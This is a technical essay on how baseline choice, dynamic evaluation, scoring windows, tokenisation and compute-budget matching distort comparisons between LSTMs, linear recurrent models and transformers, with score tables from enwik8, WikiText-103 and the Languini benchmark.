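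| LSTM | Parameters | Layers | Epochs | Gradient window (characters) | Tuning | Test score (bpc) | Gap to Transformer-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned LSTM, 2017 | 46M | 4 | 14 | 50 | automatic | 1.30 | 0.24 |
| AWD-LSTM, 2018 | 47M | 3 | 50 | 200 | coarse | 1.232 | 0.172 |
| Tuned LSTM, 2019 | 48M | 4 | 29 | 500 | automatic | 1.195 | 0.135 |

The 2017 score makes the transformer's lead 78% larger than the 2019 score does. All three models are LSTMs with standard gates or a small variation on them, so most of the difference must come from how their developers trained them. (Citing Merity's untuned LSTM stack, at 1.330, would double the smallest gap.)

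No single column explains the ranking. The AWD-LSTM trained for the most epochs but ranked second. Melis and colleagues, who trained the 2019 LSTM, suspected that the AWD-LSTM had been tuned too little.

*Transformer-XL* lists no plain LSTM on enwik8. Its strongest recurrent entry is a multiplicative LSTM, a variant whose recurrent weights depend on the current character, at 1.24. It omits the AWD-LSTM's 1.232, even though it copies another score from the same 2018 analysis. The omission hardly matters, because including that result would lower the best recurrent score by only 0.008. The 1.195 score didn't exist yet.

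The LSTM's 1.195 has had little chance to replace the older scores, because it was only a baseline in the Mogrifier paper. NLP-progress lists the AWD-LSTM's 1.232 and the larger Mogrifier's 1.122, but not the 1.195 or the plain LSTM that scored 54.6 on Penn Treebank. Leaderboards tend to record the model that a paper proposes and leave out its retrained baselines. A researcher who looks up the LSTM there will therefore usually find the score of an older, less carefully tuned one.

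### The 48.7 on WikiText-103

Later papers kept reporting an even weaker LSTM score on WikiText-103, a perplexity of 48.7. It comes from *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache* (Grave, Joulin and Usunier, 2016), where the LSTM was the starting point for adding a cache. The cache stores the model's recent hidden states together with the words that followed them, and raises the probability of those words when a similar state recurs. A cache of 2,000 words lowered the perplexity to 40.8.

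The LSTM didn't need to be especially good to show that the cache helped. It had 1,024 units, the same number that Grave and colleagues used on Penn Treebank, which has less than a hundredth of the text. They also kept the same optimizer, learning rate and 30-word gradient window, changing only the batch size, dropout rate and output layer. The setup had shown signs of weakness on Penn Treebank, where it scored 82.3, worse than the 78.4 they quoted for an LSTM from 2014.

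The table compares this score with later ones. Transformer-XL's standard version, with 151 million parameters, scores 24.0. The last column gives the difference in average loss per word.

| Recurrent model | Parameters | Test perplexity | Gap to 24.0 (points) | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 2016 | not listed | 48.7 | 24.7 | 0.71 |
| LSTM, 2018 | not listed | 36.4 | 12.4 | 0.42 |
| QRNN, 2018 | 151M | 33.0 | 9.0 | 0.32 |
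| LSTM, 2021 | not listed | 45.7 | 21.7 | 0.64 |
| AWD-LSTM, 2022 | 182M | 41.8 | 17.8 | 0.55 |

The score of 36.4 comes from Rae and colleagues, via NLP-progress. Their LSTM beat Grave and colleagues' cached model by more than four points, even without a cache.

The best score in the table, Merity and colleagues' 33.0, came from a quasi-recurrent neural network (QRNN), not an LSTM. The QRNN, a forerunner of today's linear recurrent models, computes its gates from the input with convolutions, which can run in parallel. Only a fast element-by-element update has to run one time step at a time. Merity and colleagues chose it because an LSTM took 3.1 times as long per batch and the two designs had performed equally well on smaller word-level datasets.

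That equality may not hold on WikiText-103. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) reports a validation perplexity of 32.1 for a QRNN with 154 million parameters and 37.7 for an LSTM with 162 million. The QRNN's score is almost identical to the 32.0 that Merity and colleagues had found. The two models had different dropout rates and training lengths, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design. Still, it would be wrong to cite 33.0 as the perplexity an LSTM can reach. The best score for a plain LSTM in the table is 36.4.

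Later comparisons include different subsets of these scores. *Transformer-XL* lists both the 48.7 and the 33.0, but labels only the 48.7 as a plain LSTM's score. From Rae and colleagues' paper, it includes only the 29.9 of a model with extra memory, not the 36.4. NLP-progress lists the 48.7 and the 36.4 but omits the 33.0. *Your Transformer May Not be as Powerful as You Expect* (2022) still uses the QRNN as a baseline, along with an LSTM from the same source as the cached model.

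*How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) compared the text that different architectures generate, and relied on an old score to judge its own LSTM. The paper took 48.7 as the best earlier LSTM score and concluded that its LSTM, at 45.7, was strong, though it was 9.3 points worse than the 2018 LSTM. The transformers in the comparison scored about 18.5, so some of the differences the paper found between architectures may come from comparing a weak model with strong ones.

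Citing the copied score of 48.7 exaggerated the transformer's lead on WikiText-103, but the transformer also leads without it. The 2021 saliency study also trained its own transformers, and one with 39 million parameters reached a validation perplexity of 31.4, compared with the LSTM's 37.7. The LSTM has 162 million parameters, but the parameter counts exaggerate the difference in size because about 107 million of those are word vectors, with 400 entries for each of 267,735 words.

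### What the Mogrifier study copied

In the 2019 Mogrifier study, Melis and colleagues trained their own LSTM baselines with the same tuner they used for the Mogrifier, and also listed LSTM scores from earlier papers. Readers can see how much the Mogrifier's lead depends on which baseline it is compared with.

| Dataset | Mogrifier | Copied LSTM | Retrained LSTM | Lead over copied | Lead over retrained |
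|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank (characters) | 1.131 | 1.175 | 1.143 | 0.044 | 0.012 |
| enwik8 | 1.146 | 1.232 | 1.195 | 0.086 | 0.049 |
| Multilingual Wikipedia, English | 1.305 | 1.736 | 1.338 | 0.431 | 0.033 |
| Multilingual Wikipedia, Finnish | 1.326 | 1.913 | 1.367 | 0.587 | 0.041 |

The Mogrifier's advantage would have looked nearly twice as large on enwik8, and more than ten times as large on the two Wikipedia corpora, if it had been measured against copied scores instead of retrained baselines. Model size explains part of the difference on the Wikipedia corpora, where the copied LSTMs had 8 million parameters and the retrained ones had 24 million. The enwik8 models were all about the same size.

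Melis and colleagues did not retrain Transformer-XL. Their enwik8 table has room for twelve of its scores (validation and test, with and without dynamic evaluation, for three model sizes), but seven are missing. One of the other five, the smallest model's test score of 1.01 with dynamic evaluation, came from private correspondence with Ben Krause, who had studied that method. The paper relies on that score to claim that the Mogrifier, which scored 1.012 with dynamic evaluation, matches a transformer of similar size.

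Melis and colleagues acknowledged that "fair comparison is not possible" because the experimental setups differed and so many transformer scores were missing. They put this caveat at the end of the results but left it out of the abstract, which says that the Mogrifier closes a large gap between LSTMs and transformers on enwik8.

In 2022 Melis again copied the transformers' scores and gave a similar warning. The Mogrifier had improved a great deal by then, while the small Transformer-XL's score was still 1.06. A copied score reflects only the effort made before its paper came out, so copying favours whichever architecture researchers are still improving.

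### Copied scores that may understate transformers

Transformer-XL used the model and settings chosen on enwik8 for text8 as well, "without further tuning". The resulting text8 score of 1.08 was a record, and later papers on recurrent models copied it as the transformer's result.

It is hard to tell whether this made much difference. In the 2022 comparison, the largest Transformer-XL led the best Mogrifier by 0.049 on enwik8 but only by 0.016 on text8, as one would expect if Transformer-XL's text8 settings were poor. But the small Longformer's lead over the small Mogrifier also fell, from 0.071 to 0.019, and Longformer's design choices had been tested on text8, so something about the dataset probably explains most of the drop.

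Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained transformers and linear recurrent models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. One was a standard 8-billion-parameter transformer with the Llama design, trained on a trillion tokens of Nvidia's Nemotron-CC web text. Nvidia had already trained a similar transformer on the same number of tokens from the same data and reported an average score of 60.1 on ten tests of knowledge and common sense. Allen-Zhu's model averaged about 62.6.

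Allen-Zhu first searched a wide range of learning rates and then trained every model at its best two or three. For the 8-billion-parameter transformer these were 0.002 and 0.003, each with its own weight decay. Because a single run at this size took about 40,000 hours on Nvidia H200 processors and cost roughly $100,000, Allen-Zhu tried a second learning rate instead of repeating runs with new seeds. The 64 final runs took about 1.2 million processor-hours, and developing the recurrent models and the rules for comparing them took about another million.

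The 2.5-point difference isn't purely an effect of tuning. Nvidia has not released its model, so Allen-Zhu had to copy its score of 60.1 but rescored every public model with one program. Two scoring programs in Allen-Zhu's own project could differ by a few tenths of a point on the same model, so another laboratory's program might account for some of the difference. The two transformers may also have differed in design details.

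Even so, 2.5 points is large compared with the effects such studies are designed to measure. Allen-Zhu's main proposal was to add Canon layers, which mix each token's representation with those of the three tokens before it. Adding these layers raised the transformer's ten-test average from about 62.6 to 63.6. If Allen-Zhu had used Nvidia's published score as the baseline, the improvement would have appeared to be 3.5 points instead of 1.0.

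A copied baseline could distort a comparison with recurrent models just as badly. On a wider average of 13 tests, the three 8-billion-parameter linear recurrent models without added Canon layers beat the retrained transformer by 0.4 to 1.1 points. If a paper on one of these models had copied its transformer score from Nvidia, most of its reported lead could have come from the baseline.

Copying the score of a baseline trained on different data would be even riskier. In Nvidia's runs, with model size and number of tokens held fixed, changing the training text raised the average score on ten tests from 53.2 to 60.1.

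Copying scores also understates linear recurrent models. In an earlier part of the same project, which used 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, careful tuning raised the scores of Gated DeltaNet and gated linear attention, a simpler linear recurrent model, above those in their original papers. Once every model was tuned, most of the differences between architectures disappeared at that scale. Comparing the original scores with those of a newly tuned transformer would probably have shown a gap.

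### When copying is reasonable

The main defence of copying scores is the cost of retraining. At $100,000 a run, few academic groups can retrain an 8-billion-parameter baseline even once, let alone tune it. This defence is weaker for the older benchmarks. Merity and colleagues trained their WikiText-103 model in 12 hours and their enwik8 LSTM in about two days, each on one graphics processor, so training a single better baseline was feasible. Tuning it properly was harder, because 60 trials of two days each would have kept one processor busy for four months.

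Another defence of copying scores is that a model's developers know best how to train it. Retrained baselines are often worse than published ones. Grave and colleagues' own LSTM was weaker than the one they quoted from 2014, and the LSTMs that other teams trained on WikiText-103 in 2021 and 2022 were weaker than the one from 2018. If Melis and colleagues had retrained Transformer-XL without its developers' experience, they might well have got a score worse than 1.06, which would have made the Mogrifier look better by comparison. Copying the published score at least prevents a team from beating a rival model that it has trained badly. When a copied score and a retrained one are both available under the same scoring rule, the better of the two is the fairer baseline.

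This argument applies only to scores that developers report for a model they are proposing. It covers Transformer-XL's 1.06 on enwik8 but not the LSTM's 48.7, because Grave and colleagues were proposing the cache and had no reason to spend months on the LSTM underneath it. Many copied LSTM scores likewise come from papers that were proposing something else.

As with unequal searches, a copied score is much better evidence when the model it belongs to wins than when that model loses. Transformer-XL's copied score beat the 2019 Mogrifier on enwik8 but lost to it by 3.5 points on Penn Treebank, where a better-tuned transformer might have narrowed or closed the gap.

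All of this assumes that both scores use the same tokens, test text and scoring rule. The comparison is also more reliable if the gap is larger than the spread among published scores for the weaker architecture. On WikiText-103, plain LSTMs range in perplexity from 36.4 to 48.7, a spread of 0.29 in loss, and Transformer-XL leads the best of them by 0.42, so the choice of LSTM is unlikely to decide the result. But a large gap doesn't guarantee that the lead will last. On enwik8, Transformer-XL's lead of 0.135 over the best plain LSTM was also larger than the spread of 0.105 among the three LSTM scores, and within three years a modified LSTM with longer training had removed more than nine-tenths of that lead.

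## Scoring rules that favour one architecture

Even with equal training and tuning, two models' scores may not be comparable, because researchers test them in different ways. Some let a model keep learning during the test, and some give it much more preceding text to predict from. On enwik8, allowing learning during the test was enough to change the gap between the Mogrifier and Transformer-XL by 0.084 bpc, more than twice the effect of Melis's longer training.

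### Learning from the test text

Dynamic evaluation lets a model adapt its weights to the test text as it reads. Mikolov and colleagues proposed it for neural language models in 2010, and Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*, developed the version that later papers use. They cut the test text into segments of 5 words or 20 characters and repeat four steps:

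1. The model predicts each token in the segment with its current weights.
2. The program records the loss, which never changes afterwards.
3. A gradient step changes the weights so that the segment would have been more likely.
4. The model moves on to the next segment with the new weights.

In its simple form, the update after segment $s_i$ is

$$\theta_i=\theta_{i-1}-\eta\,\nabla L(s_i)+\lambda(\theta_0-\theta_{i-1})$$

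Here $\theta_0$ are the weights from training, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\lambda$ pulls the weights back towards $\theta_0$ so old updates fade. The best version also divides each weight's gradient by its typical size on the training data. If an article keeps using an unusual name, the update after the first mention makes later mentions easier to predict. On enwik8, the benefit was clear after a few hundred characters and peaked after two or three thousand.

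The table shows enwik8 test scores with fixed weights and with dynamic evaluation.

| Model | Parameters | Fixed weights (bpc) | Dynamic evaluation (bpc) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned LSTM, 2019 | 48M | 1.195 | 1.051 | 0.144 |
| Mogrifier LSTM, 2019 | 48M | 1.146 | 1.012 | 0.134 |
| Mogrifier with redesigned cell, 2022 | 48M | 1.071 | 0.968 | 0.103 |
| Transformer-XL, 12 layers | 41M | 1.06 | 1.01 | 0.05 |
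| Mogrifier with redesigned cell, 2022 | 96M | 1.042 | 0.935 | 0.107 |
| Transformer-XL, 24 layers | 277M | 0.993 | 0.940 | 0.053 |

The recurrent models gained two to three times as much from dynamic evaluation as the transformers did. In 2019 the small Mogrifier trailed Transformer-XL by 0.086 with fixed weights and by 0.002 with dynamic evaluation. Because Transformer-XL's scores are rounded, the gap with dynamic evaluation could be anywhere from −0.003 to 0.007. Comparing the Mogrifier's dynamic-evaluation score of 1.012 with Transformer-XL's fixed-weight score of 1.06 would make the recurrent model appear ahead by 0.048.

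In 2022, Melis's 96-million-parameter Mogrifier trailed a Transformer-XL nearly three times its size by 0.049 when both models' weights were fixed. With dynamic evaluation, which updates the weights during testing, the Mogrifier beat it, 0.935 to 0.940 (lower is better).

The transformer's 0.940 comes from *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* by Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2019). They downloaded the finished 24-layer model and tuned only the dynamic evaluation settings. They let it attend to 3,800 stored positions and updated its weights every 128 characters, or about 39,000 times over the test text. The 2019 Mogrifier study, whose set-up Melis mostly followed, allowed segments of at most 50 characters, which means at least 100,000 updates. The downloaded model's version of enwik8 also had 204 distinct symbols instead of the usual 205. A lead of 0.005 is too small to mean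 much given these differences.

The 2022 record also depended on which transformers anyone had tested with dynamic evaluation. The largest Longformer scored 0.97 with fixed weights, and Melis had no dynamic-evaluation score for it. If dynamic evaluation lowered its score by 0.05, as it did for Transformer-XL, the Longformer would reach about 0.92 and beat the Mogrifier.

### Why recurrent models gain more

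Melis argues that transformers already adapt to the text through attention. Their stored keys and values work somewhat like temporary weights computed from the text, so updating the real weights through dynamic evaluation adds less. An LSTM can adapt only through its fixed-size state, so dynamic evaluation gives it a kind of memory it otherwise lacks.

Weak models have more to gain from dynamic evaluation, which explains part of the difference between architectures. On WikiText-2, in the 2017 study by Krause and colleagues, it lowered a basic LSTM's perplexity from 103.4 to 59.8, a 0.55 drop in loss, and a much better AWD-LSTM's from 66.1 to 44.3, a 0.40 drop. But the small 2022 Mogrifier and the small Transformer-XL were almost equally good with fixed weights, at 1.071 and 1.06, and the Mogrifier still gained twice as much.

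Results on text8 complicate Melis's explanation. With dynamic evaluation, the 96-million-parameter Mogrifier improved from 1.096 to 1.044 and the large Transformer-XL from 1.085 to 1.038, so the recurrent model gained only 0.005 more. The multiplicative LSTM also gained half as much on text8 (0.08) as on enwik8 (0.16). Perhaps attention already picks up the local patterns in enwik8's markup and foreign scripts, which text8 lacks, while a recurrent state mostly misses them. If so, dynamic evaluation would strongly favour recurrent models only on text of this kind.

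Newer recurrent models may not get the same benefit. The DeltaNet update from the recall experiments is itself a gradient step. If the memory matrix $W$ should return the value $v$ for the key $k$, the squared error is $\tfrac12\lVert Wk-v\rVert^2$, and one step of size $\beta$ gives

$$W-\beta(Wk-v)k^{\top}=W(I-\beta kk^{\top})+\beta vk^{\top}$$

which is exactly DeltaNet's rule. A DeltaNet layer therefore does a small version of dynamic evaluation at every token, though on its memory and not on its trained weights.

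In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, Saka (2026) found that two hybrid models, with 4 and 27 billion parameters, gained less than 1% from dynamic evaluation at every learning rate tested. Both models mix Gated DeltaNet layers with attention, and Saka interprets the result to mean that the recurrent layers already do the adapting. The attention layers could also do some of it, and large models trained on varied text may have less to learn from a new document than a model trained only on enwik8.

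### Whether adapted scores should count

One argument for counting these scores is that the model never uses a token before predicting it, so its probabilities multiply into a valid probability for the whole text. A compression program could use them to store the text, because the decoder would already have each segment it needs to repeat the weight updates. Melis also treats dynamic evaluation as a substitute, one that needs less compute, for a recurrent model with fast weights, which change with the context during training as well as testing. If transformers can adapt through attention, it seems arbitrary to forbid recurrent models from adapting in another way.

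However, most people use language models with fixed weights. Dynamic evaluation updates the weights during testing, so its score measures a model together with an optimizer. Better prediction also doesn't show that the recurrent model has acquired the abilities that attention provides. Saka tested updated weights on eight benchmarks, including several that require finding facts in long documents. When the model could no longer see part of the document, earlier weight updates on the whole document recovered none of the lost accuracy. Saka concluded that the updates capture style and vocabulary but don't help with retrieval.

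Dynamic evaluation adds a gradient computation to the forward pass used in ordinary scoring. A backward pass is usually estimated to take twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, so dynamic evaluation takes about three times as much computation as ordinary scoring, which is less than some of the methods below need. Memory is a stronger objection, because each text processed in parallel needs its own copy of the changed weights. For 96 million parameters stored in four bytes each, that is 384 megabytes per text. In 2017 Krause and colleagues reduced the memory needed by adapting only an added matrix of 250,000 parameters, which still achieved about two-thirds of the gain on enwik8.

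The extra computation that dynamic evaluation uses could instead go into a longer context. *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation* (2024) compared the two uses on PG-19, a collection of old books, with models of 150 million to 1 billion parameters. For the same computation, models with short contexts that adapted as they read did as well as or better than models with longer contexts. After finetuning on other books from the collection, the models with longer contexts did better. Dynamic evaluation therefore seems most useful when the test text differs from the training text.

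Parameter Golf, OpenAI's 2026 contest to train the best language model that fits in 16 megabytes, let entrants adapt a model to the test text if they scored each chunk before learning from it. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, such entries were valid but pushed the boundary between improving a model and improving its evaluation. One that OpenAI highlighted also reset the weights at the start of every document, so nothing it learned from one document could help with the next. The contest's rules, in *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, limited the time spent on adaptation by giving evaluation its own ten-minute cap.

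When adaptation was allowed, the 2019 Mogrifier and the small Transformer-XL were about equal at predicting or compressing enwik8, but the transformer was clearly better when both models' weights were fixed. Comparing one model's adapted score with the other's fixed-weight score doesn't show which is better in either setting.

### How much earlier text each prediction gets

Scoring a long text takes the least compute when it is cut into separate blocks, but a simple transformer then starts each block with almost no context. A recurrent model can carry its state from one block to the next, as the LSTMs in the 2017 study by Melis and colleagues did. Scoring in blocks can therefore worsen the transformer's score without affecting the recurrent model's.

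Stanić and colleagues handled this problem in the Languini benchmark by using two evaluations. Their transformer reads 512 tokens at a time and predicts the token after each one. The fast evaluation counts all 512 predictions, so a prediction has between 1 and 512 tokens of context, or about 256 on average. The slow one counts only the last 128 predictions and then moves the window forward by 128 tokens:

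| Window | Tokens read | Tokens scored |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1–512 | 386–513 |
| Second | 129–640 | 514–641 |
| Third | 257–768 | 642–769 |

In the fast evaluation, a new block starts at token 513, so the model has to predict token 514 from a single token. In the slow evaluation, it can use the 385 tokens from 129 to 513. Every scored token has at least that much context, and the average is about 448 tokens. A text of 512,000 tokens takes 3,997 windows instead of 1,000 blocks, so scoring needs about four times as much compute. Stanić and colleagues also tried steps of 64 and 32 tokens, but these needed much more compute and didn't improve the score significantly.

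*Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) analysed the contest entries and found that scoring with a window that moves 64 tokens at a time, instead of separate 1,024-token blocks, lowered the loss by 0.032 bits per byte. The model was unchanged, but scoring it took 16 times as many forward passes. Over the whole six-week contest, which had more than a thousand participants, the best verified score improved by 0.166 bits per byte, about five times as much.

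A recurrent model gets its long context without this extra work because it reads each token once. If a researcher scores a transformer in separate blocks but lets a recurrent model carry its state across them, a 0.03 bits-per-byte advantage for the recurrent model could come entirely from the scoring. Resetting the recurrent model at each block too would still disadvantage the transformer. An LSTM that effectively uses about 200 tokens would have all the context it can use well before the end of a 512-token block, while a transformer that can use all 512 would be short of context for most of it.

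The enwik8 comparisons above mostly avoid this problem because Transformer-XL stores states from earlier segments. Its position codes depend on the distance between tokens, so it can attend further back at test time than in training. But the length of this memory is another scoring choice, and shortening it to save computation could make Transformer-XL look worse.

### Batch size, dropout and temperature

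Researchers often score several stretches of text at once to save time. Each stretch begins with an empty state, so splitting a small test set into many stretches leaves more predictions with little context. When Melis and colleagues scored the word-level datasets in 2017 with 64 stretches at once, the batch size used in training, perplexity was 0.3 worse than with a batch size of 1. On Penn Treebank, each of the 64 stretches would contain only about 1,300 words. The effect on enwik8 was negligible because its test set is much larger. Transformers can be affected too. When Krause and colleagues rescored the largest Transformer-XL on WikiText-103 with a batch size of 1, they got a perplexity of 18.1 instead of the published 18.3.

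Dropout can also improve a score after training. Developers normally turn it off at test time, but they can leave it on, run the text through the model many times with different random dropout patterns, and average the predicted probabilities. The average tends to be better than a single prediction for the same reason that averaging several slightly different models tends to be better than using one. In 2017, preliminary experiments suggested that this could lower perplexity by about 0.4, or bits per character by about 0.005, using 1,000 times the computation.

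Melis and colleagues used 200 patterns in the 2019 study and found that averaging helped the Mogrifier more than the LSTM on words:

| Test perplexity | Dropout off | Averaged over 200 patterns | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Penn Treebank | 54.6 | 54.1 | 0.5 |
| Mogrifier, Penn Treebank | 51.0 | 50.1 | 0.9 |
| LSTM, WikiText-2 | 60.1 | 59.4 | 0.7 |
| Mogrifier, WikiText-2 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 1.5 |

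On enwik8, averaging improved the 48-million-parameter models by 0.006 to 0.007 bpc. That would barely affect the 0.086 gap of 2019, but it is more than half of the 0.011 gap between the small models in 2022. Melis left averaging out of the 2022 results, which makes that comparison more conservative.

The third adjustment is the softmax temperature. A model produces a number $z_i$ for every possible next token and converts these numbers into probabilities. Dividing them by a temperature $\tau$ first makes the model more or less confident:

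$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 1.25 changes them to about 75% and 25%. This lowers the average loss if the model was overconfident. Melis and colleagues chose the temperature on the validation text for their 2019 models, and Melis did the same in 2022, but neither paper gives the size of the effect. Both papers copied Transformer-XL's scores, so they could not adjust its temperature in the same way. The recurrent models in those tables may therefore have a small advantage.

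### Converting between characters, words and bytes

Scores also depend on the unit of text. A word-level model and a character-level model of the same text can be compared by their total loss. If the text has $N_c$ characters and $N_w$ words, the character model needs $\text{bpc}\times N_c$ bits in total. Spreading those bits over the words gives the equivalent perplexity:

$$\text{ppl}=2^{\,\text{bpc}\times N_c/N_w}$$

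Penn Treebank's test text has about 442,000 characters and 82,431 words, or 5.36 characters per word. The character-level Mogrifier scored 1.131 bits per character (bpc), which converts to 6.06 bits per word and a word-level perplexity of about 67. The LSTM's 1.143 bpc converts to a perplexity of about 70. A difference of only 0.012 bpc therefore corresponds to about 3 perplexity points.

The word-level Mogrifier of the same size had a perplexity of 51.0 on this text, far better than the character-level model's 67. The word-level model starts with a list of the 10,000 allowed words, while the character-level model has to learn their spelling and gives some probability to strings that aren't words. A researcher who compared a character-level recurrent model with a word-level transformer could easily mistake this advantage for an effect of attention.

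Modern models mostly use word pieces, and their vocabularies differ, so perplexity per token is even harder to compare. Loss per byte avoids the problem by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the original text. With an average loss of $L$ per token, in natural-logarithm units, and $b$ bytes per token,

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{L}{b\ln 2}$$

In Parameter Golf, tokens averaged about 2.4 bytes with a vocabulary of 1,024 pieces and about 3.7 bytes with one of 8,192. At those averages, a model with the larger vocabulary and a loss of 3.0 per token would predict text better than a model with the smaller vocabulary and a loss of 2.0, because it would need 1.17 bits per byte instead of 1.20. Their perplexities, 20.1 and 7.4, would rank them the other way round. Languini's normalised perplexity is bits per byte in exponential form, so a value of 2 equals one bit per byte.

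### Whether smaller tokens leak information

Merity argued in the SHA-RNN paper that converting scores between tokenisations can be unfair, because the scoring program reveals the correct token after each prediction, which gives models with smaller tokens hints partway through a word. A word-level model has to choose between "Dumbledore" and "Gandalf" in one guess, while a word-piece model only has to guess the first piece, and the rest is easy once "D" is revealed. Merity called this a tokenisation attack and compared it to guessing a password when the computer confirms each letter. The effect should be stronger for models with attention, because they can use the first piece to find an earlier occurrence of the name and copy the rest.

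The chain rule of probability shows that the hint doesn't reduce the total loss by itself. The probability of a word is the probability of its first piece times the probability of the rest given that piece:

$$-\log_2 p(\text{Dumbledore})=-\log_2 p(\text{D})-\log_2 p(\text{umbledore}\mid\text{D})$$

If the two names are equally likely, the word-level model's loss is 1 bit. The word-piece model's loss is also 1 bit, all of it on "D". Its perplexity per token is 1.41, compared with 2 for the word-level model, only because the same bit is averaged over two tokens. The formula for converting bits per character to perplexity corrects for this. It uses only the total loss, so the result is the same whether the uncertainty is spread evenly or concentrated in the first letter, despite Merity's objection that the formula assumes equal uncertainty in every token.

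The password comparison fails because an attacker can guess again and a language model can't. An attacker who gets confirmation after each letter needs at most 182 guesses to find a random seven-letter password, instead of 8 billion. A language model gives each letter a probability of 1/26, and multiplying seven of these gives 1 in 8 billion, the same probability as guessing the whole password at once.

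Merity had planned to support the argument with results on WikiText-103 under several tokenisations, but withdrew them because of an error in accounting for the normalisation constant and because the word-piece vocabularies didn't allow a proper comparison. Normalisation errors can have a large effect on reported perplexity. If a model's true perplexity per word is 30, dividing the total loss by a token count that is 10% too high gives 22.

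The chain rule guarantees a fair comparison only if both models predict exactly the same text and the tokenisation is reversible. If a word-level model can predict a placeholder for a rare name while the word-piece model has to spell the name out, the word-level model has the easier task.

There is also a complication that works against word pieces. A model can usually build the same string in several ways, for example "cats" as one piece or as "cat" and "s", but researchers normally score only one of them. The true probability of the string $S$ is the sum over every tokenisation $T$ that produces it:

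$$P(S)=\sum_{T\to S}P(T)\;\ge\;P(T^*)$$

where $T^*$ is the one they scored. The reported loss is therefore slightly too high for a word-piece model and exact for a character model, which has only one way to spell each string. Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, argue for using the full sum. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (2023) notes that the size of the gap depends on the model and the data, and provides a tool to measure it.

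Merity's broader worry is still reasonable, because the choice of tokens can change how well a model learns and may affect some architectures more than others. Stanić and colleagues point out that large vocabularies are especially useful to transformers with a fixed window, because each token covers more text. In their tests, 512 tokens covered about 1,450 bytes with a vocabulary of 2,048 pieces and about 2,180 bytes with a vocabulary of 131,072. A recurrent model that carries its state forward has no such window, so a larger vocabulary should help it less.

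## Which budget is held equal: parameters, tokens, operations or hours

Two models can be tuned equally carefully and scored by the same rule and still get unequal resources, because "the same budget" has several meanings. A researcher can match the models' parameter counts, the tokens they train on, the arithmetic operations they perform or the hours they train on a given machine. Matching one of these usually leaves some of the others unequal.

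The usual estimate of training computation links three of them:

$$C\approx 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens and $C$ is the number of floating-point operations, or FLOPs. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition on the forward pass and about four more operations on the backward pass, for a total of six. A model with 100 million parameters that trains on 2 billion tokens therefore needs about $1.2\times10^{18}$ operations, or 1.2 exaFLOPs.

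If this estimate were exact, two models with equal parameters and tokens would also use equal numbers of operations. But it leaves out the operations for comparing each token with earlier ones, which only attention performs. It also doesn't predict hours, because processors carry out some operations much faster than others.

| Held equal | What it controls | What it leaves free | What it tends to favour |
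|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Memory needed to store the model | Text read, operations, hours | Models that do a lot of computation with each parameter |
| Tokens | Amount of text read | Model size, operations, hours | Models that learn a lot from each token, however slowly they run |
| Operations | Arithmetic | Text read, hours | Recurrent models, especially with long contexts |
| Hours | Machine time on particular hardware | Text read, operations | Models with fast parallel code, usually transformers |

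Most older comparisons matched parameter counts, as Melis and colleagues did in 2017 with budgets of 10 and 24 million. This made sense on small datasets, where overfitting was a bigger problem than computing time. However, two models with equal parameter counts can require very different amounts of computation, because looking up an input word vector takes almost no arithmetic, while a parameter in a recurrent or attention layer is used for every token.

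### Six hours on one graphics card

Stanić and colleagues argue for matching hours, because parameter and operation counts ignore how well a model keeps a parallel processor busy. Their Languini benchmark gives every model the same number of hours on an Nvidia RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. The training itself can happen on any machine. A researcher measures the model's speed $v$ on the RTX 3090, in tokens per second, and works out how many tokens it would process in $h$ hours:

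$$T=3600\,v\,h$$

They compared a transformer based on GPT-2 with a linear recurrent model they call the quasi-LSTM. It is an LSTM whose gates and candidate memory do not depend on $h_{t-1}$, so the program can compute blocks of 8 or 16 tokens in parallel. The plain LSTM was too slow to include in the main experiments, but they measured its speed. The table shows the "small" version of each model.

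| Model | Tokens per second | Tokens in 6 hours | Hours for 1.2 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 55,416 | 1.20 billion | 6 |
| Quasi-LSTM | 11,143 | 0.24 billion | 30 |
| Plain LSTM | 1,464 | 0.03 billion | 227 |

The GPT has 111 million parameters and the quasi-LSTM 117 million. A forward pass over 512 tokens takes 110 billion operations in the GPT and 107 billion in the quasi-LSTM. Matching parameters, tokens or operations would therefore give the two models nearly the same training run, but with equal hours the GPT trains on five times as much text as the quasi-LSTM.

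Stanić and colleagues then looked for the best model size and batch size for each design at five time budgets. The scores are normalised perplexities (lower is better) from their slow sliding-window evaluation.

| Hours | GPT | GPT exaFLOPs | Quasi-LSTM | Quasi-LSTM exaFLOPs | GPT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.262 | 0.77 | 2.518 | 0.24 | 0.256 |
| 12 | 2.197 | 1.54 | 2.463 | 0.41 | 0.266 |
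| 24 | 2.146 | 3.08 | 2.361 | 0.61 | 0.215 |
| 48 | 2.087 | 5.93 | 2.280 | 1.21 | 0.193 |
| 96 | 2.032 | 11.86 | 2.215 | 2.42 | 0.183 |

The GPT wins at every time budget. At 96 hours, the scores of 2.032 and 2.215 correspond to 1.02 and 1.15 bits per byte.

Matching operations instead of hours narrows the GPT's lead over the quasi-LSTM but doesn't reverse it. Stanić and colleagues write that the quasi-LSTM beats the GPT after roughly 2 exaFLOPs, but their results show the opposite. The GPT scored 2.197 after 1.54 exaFLOPs (lower is better), while the quasi-LSTM scored 2.215 after 2.42. Interpolating between the GPT's runs gives it a score of about 2.16 at 2.42 exaFLOPs, a lead of 0.05. At 96 hours, its lead is 0.183, more than three times as large.

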